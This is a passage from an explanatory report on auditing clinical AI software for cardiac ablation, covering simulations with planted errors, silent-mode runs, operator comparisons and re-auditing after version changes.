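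A hospital could borrow several methods from Festor and colleagues' simulation. Specialists who were not taking part checked that the scenarios were believable. Every physician received safe advice first, to establish some trust in the system. Afterwards, the investigators told the physicians that the recommendations had been invented, so that the experience would not distort their opinion of real systems.

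Operators may behave differently in a simulation because they know it is a test. They also can't move the catheter to check a doubtful signal unless the team has recorded signals from other positions, and a short session won't reproduce the conditions three hours into a procedure. Invented mistakes may be easier to spot than the classifier's own, so real labelling errors that the panel has found in earlier cases are probably the best test material. The simulation can't test for irrelevant targets either.

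Planting such errors in live procedures would make the test more realistic, but an operator who acted on one would leave a permanent scar with no medical purpose. At Team B's rate, ten planted errors would lead to five such lesions, and at Team A's rate, nine. A supervisor could stand by to stop the operator, but the patient's safety would then depend on another person noticing the error in time, which is the ability being tested. Hiding correct proposals to test for omission errors could also harm the patient, who might not get a useful lesion. Even errors that operators caught would lengthen the procedure, and operators who knew that some tags were fake might reject sound ones.

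In live procedures, the hospital can safely record how operators respond to mistakes the software makes on its own. It can also run the software in silent mode, with the output hidden until the procedure is over. Amoei and colleagues want buyers to insist on the right to do this. A silent run doesn't influence treatment, and it shows where the software and unaided operators disagree. It doesn't show whether operators would defer to wrong advice, so the hospital also needs the simulation.

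### Repeating the audit

The hospital should compare operators by their experience with dispersion as well as by seniority. It could also compare early and late sites in the same procedure, and different types of catheter. Each division leaves fewer proposals in each group. If Team B's 20 wrong proposals were split equally among four operators, one who accepted three of five would have an acceptance rate with a 95% interval of 23% to 88%. Giving every operator the same set of recorded cases makes comparisons fairer, and combining several sessions makes them more precise. The cases need to change between sessions, or operators will remember the answers.

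Questionnaires about trust can't replace these measurements. Strong and colleagues found that only 6 of the 57 medical studies that measured trust had checked whether that trust matched the AI's performance. They advise combining trust ratings with measures of what clinicians do and whether the advice was correct.

The hospital should also read some of the cases behind the numbers. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that frequent corrections do not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends examining why reviewers rejected proposals and how much time they had. Reviewing Team A's eight mistaken rejections might show that one operator routinely misjudges the cycle length, or that the team was hurrying at the end of the day. Operators will be more honest about their initial judgements if the hospital uses them to improve the work and not to punish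 individuals.

Amoei and colleagues recommend auditing the tool again after any material change of version and giving named people the authority to pause it. A hospital that moved from AF-Xplorer to AF-Xplorer II, which has new classifiers and a single red level, would need a new audit because both the software's mistakes and the operators' response to them could have changed.
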